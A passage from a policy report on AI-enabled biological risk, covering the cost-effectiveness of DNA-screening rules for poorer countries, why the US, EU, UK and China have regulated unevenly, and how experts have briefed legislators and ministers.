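The answer would change if she counted lives saved in every country. Suppose the same epidemic would kill 10 million people worldwide. The rule would then save 2,000 lives in expectation, at $100 each, making it twenty times as cost-effective as vaccination. But 1,980 of those lives would be saved in other countries, whose governments are not paying for the rule.

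The national ranking is also less certain than it looks. The table shows how much each assumption would have to change, with the others held fixed, for the rule to save as many citizens as vaccination.

| Assumption | Value in the example | Value at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the epidemic | 1% | 5% |
| Share of that chance the rule removes | 2% | 10% |
| Citizens killed | 100,000 | 500,000 |
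| Yearly cost of the rule | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost of saving a life by vaccination | $2,000 | $10,000 |

Smaller changes can together make the two options equal, for example if the yearly chance were 2% and the rule removed 5% of it. They would also be equal if most of the $200,000 went to drafting the rule, so that the money covered five years of protection instead of one.

The last row of the table may matter most in practice. Health services in rich countries routinely pay far more than $10,000 to save a life, because they adopted the cheaper ways of saving lives long ago. A rich country and a poor one could hold the same beliefs about the epidemic, and it could still be sensible for the rich one to adopt the rule and the poor one to put it off. So when poor countries act later than rich ones, that doesn't show that their ministers take the risk less seriously.

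The share of the risk that a rule removes will also differ between countries. If a country is home to large DNA suppliers or AI developers, its rules affect customers everywhere, and 10% might be realistic. For a small country that buys all its DNA abroad, even 2% is generous. At 0.1%, the rule would save only 100 people worldwide, which is no better than vaccination even for someone who counts every life equally.

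The 1% chance is also on the high side. The median forecast was 0.3% a year for the whole world, and at that rate the rule would save six citizens and 600 people worldwide. A quarter of the forecasters put the chance at 0.005% or lower. At 0.005%, the rule would save ten people worldwide, and vaccination would be the better choice whether the government counted only its citizens or everyone. These forecasts were for any epidemic that killed at least 100,000 people, and one that killed 10 million would be rarer.

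### Why the world can still spend too little

The minister's choice is reasonable for her country, but it gives a poor result if every minister makes it. Suppose six countries are in the same position, and each country's rule removes 2% of whatever risk the others leave. If all six adopt the rule, the chance of the epidemic falls by about 11%, and each country saves about 114 of its own citizens, more than the 100 it would save by vaccination.

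But any one of the six countries would do better still by leaving the rule to the other five. It would save about 96 citizens through its neighbours' rules and another 100 by spending its own money on vaccines. Each government can work this out, so without an agreement none of them adopts the rule, although all six would be better off if they all did. With twenty countries, each would save about 330 citizens under an agreement, but each would still be tempted to leave the rule to the others.

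The usual remedies are a treaty or outside money. A donor who cares about lives everywhere should be willing to pay $200,000 for the rule, since it saves people at $100 each, and the ministry could then spend its own budget on vaccines. Canada's grant works roughly like this, closing the minister's priority gap by lowering the rule's cost to her ministry.

However, the offer has to add to existing aid. If the donor pays for the rule by cutting its support for vaccination, the ministry is no better off.

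### Cheap measures

Advocates of early action can fairly object that the example overstates the rule's cost. At $40,000 the rule would match vaccination, and some useful measures would cost less. Masisi and colleagues argue that African countries could carry out most of their recommendations without new regulators. They suggest asking applicants about AI on existing biosafety forms. They also suggest that research funders require anyone planning AI-assisted biological work to describe how others might misuse it. Reviewers could pass low-risk projects quickly and save their time for work that combines dangerous pathogens with advanced design tools. An existing institution could name one person to coordinate the ministries.

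If changing the forms and giving some training to the people who read them cost $10,000, the change would equal vaccination in the example even if it removed only 0.5% of the risk. The money might never have gone to vaccines anyway, because research funders and health ministries usually have separate budgets.

Countries can also share the work a measure requires. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation, has started a consortium on DNA screening with a group for Africa. A common minimum standard for suppliers would spare each country from having to write its own, and a foreign company has more reason to listen to a region than to a single country that buys little.

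An honest scientist will answer a new question on an application form and may think harder about the experiment, which helps to prevent accidents. Someone who plans to hurt people will lie or never apply. Even low-cost measures like this take up expert time, which is the scarcest resource in many of these countries. If no reviewer understands the answers, the question only adds paperwork and perhaps a false sense of security.

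### Preparing for any outbreak

Preparing for outbreaks in general avoids much of the conflict between urgent and distant needs. Suppose the ministry in the example could spend its $200,000 on disease surveillance, which would save 60 people a year from measles, cholera and other familiar diseases. Surveillance would also reduce deaths in a large epidemic by 5%, because the country would notice the epidemic sooner. That adds 0.01 × 0.05 × 100,000, or 50 expected lives. The total is 110 lives, slightly more than vaccination would save, and more than half of them would be saved even if AI never helped anyone cause an epidemic.

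These numbers are also invented, and real surveillance could easily do worse. But the minister could defend the spending at the next election, because the measles cases are real and people will have seen the clinics.

Surveillance begins to help only after people have fallen ill, though, so it cannot replace controls on DNA orders or dangerous experiments. It may even increase the need for them, because more people now handle dangerous samples in the laboratories that African countries built up after Ebola and Covid-19, often without a full-time safety officer. It would make sense to include that officer's salary in the original funding request for each new laboratory, while the finance minister still has the last outbreak in mind.

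## Whether low concern explains slow regulation

The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China are better places to test whether low concern slows regulation than poor countries, which may be unable to enforce a rule however worried their officials are. All four have money, expertise and officials who acknowledge AI-biosecurity risk. If low concern were the main obstacle, they should all have binding rules by now.

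They have some, with large gaps in different places. This was the position in late November 2026:

| Government | What officials have acknowledged | What binds | What is voluntary or only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Risk from AI and synthetic DNA, in the 2023 executive order and the 2025 AI Action Plan | Conditions on federal research money, including DNA screening (in full force from October 2027) | Federal tests of AI models; screening for private buyers |
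| European Union | Biological weapons as a risk of advanced AI, in the AI Act | Duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, enforceable since August 2026 | DNA screening, in a Biotech Act proposed in December 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Lower barriers to biological harm, in the plans for the AI Biosecurity Lab | Only general laws on weapons, laboratories and pathogens | DNA screening guidance of 2024; tests by the AI Security Institute |
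| China | Misuse of AI for biological weapons, in a 2024 safety framework | The Biosecurity Law of 2021, which covers research and laboratories | The safety framework; DNA screening by individual companies |

Officials can acknowledge a risk without having to act on it, so these statements are weak evidence that anyone in government is worried. Laws would be better evidence, but using them here would be circular, because we are trying to find out whether low concern explains the lack of them.

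### The United States

American officials have known for twenty years that DNA sales are a weak point. Hopkins recounts that in December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended focusing on the point at which a customer orders synthetic DNA. The health department issued voluntary guidance in 2010. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the history as a progression of reactive steps by government and companies.

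Worry about AI sped up regulation at first. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 directed agencies to make screening a condition of research funding, and the White House published a screening framework six months later. The order also required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government, with a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his administration described such rules as barriers to American leadership in AI. Hopkins notes that the revocation put the screening framework's status in doubt.

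The new administration did not dismiss the biological risk. Trump's order of 5 May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. It was also meant to extend screening to research without federal money, which makes up an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The AI Action Plan called for screening again that July. But the 90-day deadline passed, and on 2 October 2026, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that a stricter standard would start in eleven days and the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised.

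The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late by NTI's count. It is stricter than the old framework, which relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Suppliers must now use screening software verified by the standards agency NIST, check their customers, and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose access to federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. But the policy does not take full effect until October 2027, four years after Biden's order, and a later president can change it.

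Low attention may explain part of the delay. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, biosecurity "largely fell off their radar" after the administration promised a replacement, until incidents involving frontier models in 2026 revived interest.

However, the May 2025 order also required a new policy on dangerous pathogen research within 120 days. Many Republicans blame such research for Covid-19, so there was concern about it. The policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means work that could make a biological agent more harmful. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* dates it to 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The administration missed this deadline on a subject it cared about, so it would probably have missed the one on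 DNA with the same level of concern.

### The European Union

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating the models themselves. Its AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble lists biological risks among the systemic risks. The duties took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

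The Act does much less about biological design tools. These duties apply only to general-purpose models, and the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

No EU-wide rule yet requires DNA screening either. The Commission proposed one on 16 December 2025, as part of a Biotech Act that would cover every business selling or making synthetic DNA in the EU. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that suppliers would also have to report suspicious transactions and that benchtop machines would need built-in screening. Fines could reach 5% of annual global revenue. According to Hopkins, adoption is expected in 2027.

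Europe's lead in regulating AI models owes much to timing. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, so lawmakers already had a bill under negotiation and added general-purpose models to it.

### The United Kingdom

British ministers are concerned enough about the risk to spend money on it, yet they have made the fewest rules. In its text on the AI Biosecurity Lab, carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the government acknowledges that capable AI "could lower barriers to harmful activity". The lab will receive £100 million of a £165 million initiative, and the rest will go to disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports a further 120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests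 frontier models.

Neither body can order a company to do anything. The institute needs developers' consent to test their models, and the lab will be an independent non-profit research organisation. DNA screening is voluntary too. The October 2024 guidance describes good practice for suppliers and customers, but Hopkins notes that it lacks even the American condition on research funding.

Britain has no real equivalent of congressional gridlock, because a government with a majority in Parliament can usually pass the bills it wants. Ministers seem to prefer creating institutions to passing laws. Reid describes a strategy of setting up bodies outside existing departments, so that Britain can act as an "honest broker" and stay relevant despite lagging behind America and China in AI. The government may also be somewhat complacent. Its *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) list "Mitigating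 risk of AI use to develop bioweapons" among the successes of the country's 2023 biosecurity strategy.

### China

China's Biosecurity Law, which took effect in April 2021, covers epidemics, laboratories, bioterrorism and biotechnology research, and requires approval or registration for riskier research. Legislators wrote it before chatbots could help with biology. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later, does cover the misuse of AI for biological weapons, but it is only guidance.

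According to Hopkins, China has no national policy on DNA screening. This matters beyond China because about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are there, according to ChinaTalk. Large Chinese suppliers such as BGI and Tsingke Biotech have joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, and attest that they screen their orders.

Slow lawmaking explains the delay in China even less well than it does in Britain. China's binding rules on public chatbots, which deal mainly with what chatbots may tell people, took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. Officials who could act that quickly could also have written a rule on DNA orders by now. They seem to have given it a lower priority, although they may believe that the Biosecurity Law's controls on laboratories already do enough.

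### Using the law to hand

These governments have access to the same research but have regulated different parts of the problem. Their level of concern seems unlikely to explain this. The tools they already had explain it better. The US government funds a great deal of biology research, so it could attach conditions to grants without asking Congress. The EU was already negotiating an AI bill, and China had a biosecurity law finished during the pandemic.

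A rule can also stall because it is part of a larger bill. New Zealand's government included mandatory screening of DNA orders in a gene technology bill, which Hopkins reports has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. That dispute has left the country without a screening law, and could continue to do so even if every legislator agreed on screening.

### Competition between states and firms

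Competition is a good explanation for the lack of federal rules on American AI models. The administration that revoked Biden's order wanted American companies to stay ahead, and it saw a reporting requirement as a burden that Chinese rivals did not face. British ministers also have a reason not to drive AI companies away.

Rivalry between the United States and China explains much less about the slow regulation of DNA screening. ChinaTalk argues that screening puts little burden on AI developers, because it falls to DNA suppliers, and that neither Washington nor Beijing has strong reasons to oppose it. Hopkins notes, however, that mistrust can still stop the two countries from sharing information about suspicious customers or orders.

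Rivalry with China has also produced rules. Congress passed the BIOSECURE Act, under which the government is due to publish a list of "biotechnology companies of concern" by 18 December 2026. According to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026), Congress also passed a law that allows limits on American investment in Chinese technology, and the Treasury has proposed using it to ban certain investments in Chinese biotechnology. Congress can therefore legislate on biotechnology when members see a contest with China. The bills on DNA screening have support from both parties but have not been treated as equally urgent, so their delay looks more like a result of lower priority than of simple gridlock.

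### What companies want

Many of the companies that would have to screen DNA orders are asking for rules that require it, although companies are usually suspected of blocking rules that would cost them money. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, explains that screening is costly, delays some orders and sometimes means turning away a customer, who may then buy from a supplier that doesn't check. He calls the present arrangement largely an "honor system" and wants Congress to make every supplier bear the cost.

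AI executives agree with him. In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress for mandatory screening and record-keeping, according to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*. Their signatures are weak evidence of public spirit, because the rules would apply to another industry. The DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies also signed, which is stronger evidence because they would have to comply.

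Suppliers that already screen would also benefit from a screening rule, because it would raise their competitors' costs. Hopkins warns that such rules can entrench the largest firms. Still, companies that want a rule for selfish reasons are not delaying it.

The industry's support also does not mean that voluntary screening works well. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered genetic material from a dangerous influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped it. Those 36 included 12 of the 13 consortium members tested.

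Industry influence could matter more for rules on AI models, but the evidence from these cases is circumstantial. The British lab will depend heavily on credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Reid quotes Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and used to be the prime minister's AI adviser, praising the lab. Links like these would make it awkward for ministers to impose strict duties on the same companies, but they do not show that anyone persuaded ministers not to pass a law.

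### Disagreement about what to regulate

Rules for screening DNA orders are hard to write. Regulators must decide which sequences are dangerous, how closely an order has to match one, and what a supplier should do about an uncertain result. Zakaria and colleagues find that suppliers and regulators use different lists, criteria and procedures, so the same order can get different results. AI makes the rules harder to write because it can produce sequences that don't resemble anything on a list. Ram describes the American standard as moving from judging what a sequence looks like to judging what it does, which is much harder.

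Specialists who support the new American policy also disagree about it. According to 王, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Science* that some of its key terms are vague. Gigi Gronvall worries that the policy concentrates on synthetic DNA and leaves open other routes to a dangerous pathogen.

Hopkins argues that a screening mandate could become a paperwork exercise without reliable ways to test screening software, and such methods are only now emerging. That makes some delay in setting the technical standard reasonable, but it is a weak reason for having no rule at all, because a legislature can require screening and leave the details to an agency, as the main American bill would.

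### Congress and its bills

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced that bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on 29 January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening of orders and customers, set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, and order a review of which federal bodies oversee what, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. A House bill on screening followed on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

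Neither bill had passed by mid-November. NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the combined bill early in the session that begins in January 2027. Unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Hopkins counts 18 federal actions on DNA screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018, and treats the increase as a sign of momentum. The increase does show that officials know about the problem, but the 18 actions include letters, reports, strategies and several bills, and no Act of Congress. The only statute in force on Hopkins's list is a 2022 California law that concerns the state's public universities. Hopkins notes that Congress has enacted fewer bills than ever before, so DNA screening is not unusual in lacking a federal law.

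### Countries with no developers to regulate

A small country's government could be very worried about AI models and still have no sensible law to pass about them. Most countries have no frontier AI company, and Peru, for example, can't send inspectors to a developer in San Francisco. The European Union can impose legal obligations on American developers because they want to sell to its 450 million people, but a small country that tried the same might lose access to their products.

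DNA is a little different, because it has suppliers in many more places. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. They say the reason is often cost, unclear rules or governments that have not yet taken up the subject, rather than opposition. In interviews across 15 African countries, researchers said their suppliers did little or no screening, largely because few of those countries had clear regulations.

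This explains why suppliers don't screen, but not why the regulations are missing. A government that has "not yet taken up the subject" may never have heard of it, as Sarawagi and Namdeo suspect.

Hopkins compares New Zealand, which has a small market but has drafted a screening law, with China and India, which have large markets and no screening policy. Hopkins attributes the difference to informal networks among officials in Western capitals and to weaker diplomatic ties between the United States and the two Asian countries. If officials take up screening because colleagues abroad tell them about it, then information matters, at least for getting a proposal written. New Zealand's bill has stalled, which suggests that information matters less once a proposal exists.

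Small countries can also benefit from other countries' rules. Hopkins estimates that American requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's DNA orders, counting those filled by foreign suppliers that sell in the United States. That estimate assumes a rule covering the whole American market, and no such rule exists yet.

### The charge that Washington worried too much

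Some critics have made the opposite complaint, that funded advocates gave AI-made bioweapons too much weight in Washington. In autumn 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding a programme that placed AI policy fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It later reported on the foundation's grants to RAND, which had advised the White House on Biden's order. The critics said this network steered officials towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as biased algorithms and misinformation. They also suspected that strict rules would benefit the biggest AI companies.

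The advocates replied that the funding did not determine what fellows or researchers recommended, and that governments can deal with present and future harms at the same time.

The critics were right that the evidence was thin in 2023, and they had a point about the network. Advocates of screening still work closely together, as Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) make fairly clear in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio, published its strategy for DNA security in June 2026 on the website of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that helped organise the open letter to Congress that month. The strategy's goals are public and include getting more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Most campaigns work this way, but a legislator who hears the same message from several organisations should not assume that they reached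 it independently.

RAND's early experiment on attack plans counts against the stronger version of the charge, that donors were paying the think tank to raise alarm. The experiment found that chatbots made no significant difference, which would be an odd result to publish if the charge were true.

The policy record is also hard to reconcile with the claim that advocates captured Washington. They got an executive order that lasted 15 months and, three years after the order, a condition on grants. They may still have taken up too much of officials' time. To show that this harmed work on bias or misinformation, a critic would need an example of a rule that failed because officials were busy with biology, and mostly different agencies handle biology and those issues.

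### How much low concern can explain

In the United States, low concern can explain some of the timing. The policy of November 2026 came three years after Biden's order and was 15 months late. Even if inattention caused that whole delay, it would not explain the other 21 months, and the change of president and ordinary administrative slowness probably account for much of the delay. Congress could still extend the rule to private buyers, and more concern among its members might help if they came to care about screening as much as they care about Chinese biotechnology.

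Britain and China are better examples of a priority gap. Both governments have acknowledged the danger in writing and could probably have made DNA screening compulsory by now, but they have put other things first. Their ministers might respond to evidence that voluntary screening fails, but they don't need to be told again that the risk exists.

All four governments acknowledge the risk, so they provide no evidence about what happens where officials have never heard of it. Acknowledging the risk is clearly not enough to produce a rule, but it may well be necessary. Most countries whose AI strategies don't mention biosecurity also have no rules on AI-assisted biology. This is consistent with acknowledgement being necessary, but a lack of staff would produce the same pattern.

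Low concern could best explain slow regulation in countries that have their own DNA suppliers, a working regulator and little contact with the specialists who worry about AI-biosecurity risk. India may be one. It has a large market and a government able to regulate, and no foreign company or parliament prevents it from setting a rule for domestic suppliers. Nobody seems to have asked Indian officials what they know about DNA screening, but if they know little, that would be a plausible reason for its absence.

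In small countries that import both their AI and their synthetic DNA, low concern explains very little of the delay in regulating AI models, because even an alarmed government would have few ways to act. But it may explain why these countries have not taken simpler steps, such as telling public laboratories to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. That step requires hardly any money and no inspectors abroad, but officials have to know that such suppliers exist.

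## How experts have tried to inform policymakers

Experts have warned officials about AI-biosecurity risk in private briefings, congressional hearings, open letters, scientific reports and workshops. It is usually easy to find out who spoke and what they asked for, but much harder to tell whether they influenced policy, because governments seldom explain where they got the idea for a rule, and several groups often asked for the same rule at once.

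### Test tubes at the White House

In 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a sealed container of test tubes into the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing. According to RAND, he was there to brief officials on AI and pandemics, and he said a chatbot had helped him prepare the container. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes the container as a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube.

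The box was a clever way to persuade officials. AI-biosecurity risk has had no focusing event, and a physical object is about the closest substitute an expert can bring to a meeting, because an official might remember it even after forgetting the slides.

Casagrande's box of test tubes was weaker as evidence, because he already had training that most people lack and the box couldn't show how much the chatbot contributed or whether a search engine would have done as well. Researchers later ran trials to measure how much chatbots help, and the laboratory trial found no significant advantage for novices. A year after the briefing, CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, still described two camps. Optimists stressed that decades of warnings had passed without a major attack, while pessimists cited experiments that seemed to show how easy the work had become. Officials who saw only the box would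 not have heard the optimists' argument.

President Biden's White House was working on the safety of biotechnology before Casagrande's briefing in 2023. In *Remarks by Dr. Liz Sherwood-Randall, Assistant to the President for Homeland Security* (2024), Sherwood-Randall pointed to an executive order on biotechnology from September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. Biden's executive order on AI, which included rules on DNA screening and biological models, followed in October 2023. The briefing may have affected how much of the AI order dealt with biology, but only the people who drafted it would know.

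RAND also writes that policymakers "have taken note" of the danger, and mentions the 2025 AI Action Plan and Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review. Neither is much evidence of this briefing's effect. Casagrande briefed officials in the Biden administration, and the AI Action Plan came from the Trump administration.

### Hearings in Congress

At a public hearing on 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI could enable many more people to carry out a large biological attack. His recommendations included mandatory testing of new models. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also testified.

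That September, the subcommittee's two senior members, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing system for advanced models. The testimony may have helped prompt the proposal, but Sam Altman of OpenAI had already suggested licensing to the same subcommittee in May. Congress did not enact the proposal.

The three-year period in Amodei's Senate testimony has now passed. He was broadly right about models' knowledge, since they matched expert virologists on a difficult test in 2025. It is still unproven whether many more people could carry out an attack with AI's help. A senator could fairly conclude either that Amodei saw the trend early or that he overstated its practical effect.

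By 2025, witnesses and legislators had test results to discuss. SecureBio reports in its *2025 in Review* that speakers referred to its virology test throughout a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing on AI and biology. SecureBio is describing its own influence, but the claim is plausible because a single score is easy to repeat. SecureBio also acknowledges in the review that nobody yet knows how scores on such tests translate into real-world risk, a caveat that is harder to explain in a five-minute round of questions.

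The committee later received the House bill on DNA screening, introduced in August 2026. Some of its members had by then already heard about the virology test, but we can't infer from this how they will vote.

Policy documents occasionally cite expert work directly. An April 2024 congressional letter on DNA screening has a footnote citing an October 2023 report by Sophie Rose and Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank (Office of Rep. Julia Brownley, 2024). The letter's signatories wanted regular stress tests of DNA suppliers, with confidential reports on the results twice a year.

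A footnote shows that someone in a legislator's office found the report useful, but the report may not have changed anyone's mind, since staff also look for sources to support views they already hold. Biden's order had already told the Department of Homeland Security to lead such stress tests, so the letter was partly a request to do an existing job thoroughly.

### A commission of former officials

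The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense is a privately funded group of former senior policymakers who advise on American biodefence. It met in Washington on 4 June 2026 to discuss AI. Its co-chairs are Donna Shalala, a former health secretary, and Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security.

The Atlantic Council's *Pandora's prompt* (2026) listed four panels. In the first, staff from OpenAI and Anthropic were to explain what their safety tests had found. The others covered the intentions of possible attackers, defences beyond DNA screening, and whether governments and outside evaluators can see enough of what AI systems do. The speakers included people from RAND, NTI and Microsoft.

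The June meeting's result is easier to trace than most. In July, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense added AI to its list of technology priorities for biodefence, which had stood at fifteen since 2021. The Commission's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) links the decision directly to the meeting. The report recommends spending on disease surveillance, tests of AI models before release, and tools for tracing a pathogen's origin.

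Even so, the Commission chose the subject and the speakers, so it was presumably concerned before they spoke. It also has no budget or legal power of its own. Its members have useful contacts in Washington, but like everyone else, they now have to persuade policymakers.

The update reports that people with modest scientific training wrote significantly better plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a frontier model, but it omits the less alarming laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. An official who relied on the update would think the evidence more settled than it is.

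### An open letter to Congress

The evening before the Commission met, scientists and technology executives published the open letter asking Congress to require DNA screening and record-keeping. At least three people on the Commission's programme had signed it, including Kevin Esvelt of MIT. The signatories also included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

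Some less obvious names on the list may have mattered more, because a legislator who distrusts AI companies, or who thinks people exaggerate the danger, could find someone there to trust. Sayash Kapoor co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book sceptical of grand claims about AI, and Gerald Parker used to run biosecurity policy at the White House.

*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) calls the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and states that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". This wording made it easier for the signatories to agree. They were not trying to change how policymakers perceive AI risk. A senator could believe that chatbots are useless in a laboratory and still accept their case, which rests partly on a weakness that biologists recognised more than twenty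 years ago.

The letter reached Congress. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), an official advisory body of senators, representatives and outside experts, put it near the top of its June newsletter. NSCEB (2026) counted 69 signatories. Mint reports that policy advocates called the executives' support a significant factor in the Senate bill's prospects, but advocates have an obvious reason to think so.

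The Senate bill was introduced four months before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused it. The House bill and November's policy for federally funded researchers came after the letter, but President Trump had ordered the policy over a year earlier than the letter. Both the letter and the final policy include a record-keeping requirement for suppliers, but outsiders can't tell whether officials had planned this before the letter. The letter's main request was for Congress to act "this session", but Congress had not done so by mid-November.

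The advisory commission has a better claim to have influenced the Senate bill. The commission's newsletter says the bill reflects parts of a recommendation from its April 2025 report. The commission also says that Congress had enacted 26 provisions based on its recommendations by June 2026. Most of its work concerns the competitiveness of American biotechnology, which is easier to win support for. It probably also helps that some of the people who write the recommendations can introduce them as bills.

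### Statements across borders

In April 2026, leading AI scientists from China and the West met at the Royal Society in London for the fifth International Dialogue on AI Safety. Bengio and Russell had started the series in 2023 with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. After three days, the participants signed a statement asking states to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

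In Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), scientists wanted the leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models for biological risks. They proposed tiers of oversight modelled on biosafety levels, which require stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. They also called mandatory DNA screening "an immediate priority" and asked governments to invest in defences, especially in regions where weak biosecurity leaves everyone exposed.

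The scientists expected serious cyberattacks within a year and placed biological misuse "on a slower timeline", so a minister who prioritized cybersecurity would be following their advice. But they also asked governments to prepare for biological misuse before the danger arrives.

Tsinghua published the statement in Chinese as well as English, so Chinese officials could read it in their own language from an institution they know. It is harder to find out what they did with it. A shared statement can give officials in two rival governments a text that neither government wrote, but they do not have to use it.

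NTI has tried to keep similar conversations going between crises. Its AIxBio Global Forum brings together scientists, companies and policymakers, and more than 25 of them attended the first meeting. In 2025, more than 35 experts joined the forum in a public statement, according to NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks* (2025). They repeated the two standard fears about AI and biological weapons, and also warned that AI could make existing defences less effective. They asked governments, companies and funders to develop safeguards together, but set no deadlines.

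NTI and Concordia AI, an organisation working on AI safety in China and Singapore, have since used the forum to set up a more concrete project, a working group on how to test AI models for biological abilities. Its experts come from organisations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Officials would still have to adopt the testing methods it develops. This part of the forum's work is most likely to help a government that is already worried but does not know how to test a model.

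In December 2025, INHR, a non-profit organisation with an office in Geneva, submitted 20 recommendations to a United Nations disarmament meeting. They came out of a dialogue on military AI among retired generals, diplomats and specialists from the United States, China and other countries. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) lists 14 endorsing organisations, including INHR itself, Tianjin University's biosafety centre, St Petersburg State University, the United Services Institution of India and a body based partly in Guinea.

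The first group of recommendations is about training people. Another is for each government to name one agency as its official contact on AI and biology, which would give foreign experts someone to call. The recommendations also include a process for giving members of the Biological Weapons Convention scientific advice on AI.

Getting Russian, Chinese and American institutions to sign the same text was an achievement, but it required soft language. Many of the recommendations only ask governments to "consider" acting. The treaty's members could not agree even on a programme of work that month, so the recommendations were unlikely to bring quick results, however good they were.

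### A scientific report written for ministers

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, is the most ambitious attempt to give policymakers a common set of facts. World leaders asked for it at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. The first edition appeared in January 2025, an interim update in October, and the second edition in February 2026.

More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel. The nominating countries include India, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile and Mexico, so the report reaches well beyond the governments usually involved in AI policy. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, is not on the list.

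The International AI Safety Report describes the policymaker's problem as an "evidence dilemma". Acting early can lock in rules that don't work, while waiting for proof can leave people exposed. The 220-page report makes no policy recommendations. This probably helps governments that disagree about regulation to support it, but ministers will still need advice on what their own countries should do.

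The 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most advanced models and drops bias, privacy and copyright, which the first edition covered. Biology benefits from the narrower scope, with a mention in the opening summary of developments and a section of about seven pages. Yet the two ministers who wrote forewords, Kanishka Narayan of the United Kingdom and Ashwini Vaishnaw of India, do not mention biology. Vaishnaw stresses inclusion, institutional readiness and fair access to computing power and data.

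His foreword is strong evidence that someone has told the Indian government about the risk, but it doesn't show that he read the biology section, or that anyone discussed it with the officials who would have to write a rule on DNA orders.

In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that slow progress on managing the risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He did not expect that month's AI summit in India to produce treaties, but he hoped it would help countries coordinate informally.

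The report is also less independent of the other efforts than an official might assume. All four founders of the International Dialogues worked on it, Bengio as chair and the others as senior advisers. Bengio and Russell also testified beside Amodei in 2023. Some overlap is unsurprising, since governments turn to eminent people.

### Workshops and exercises

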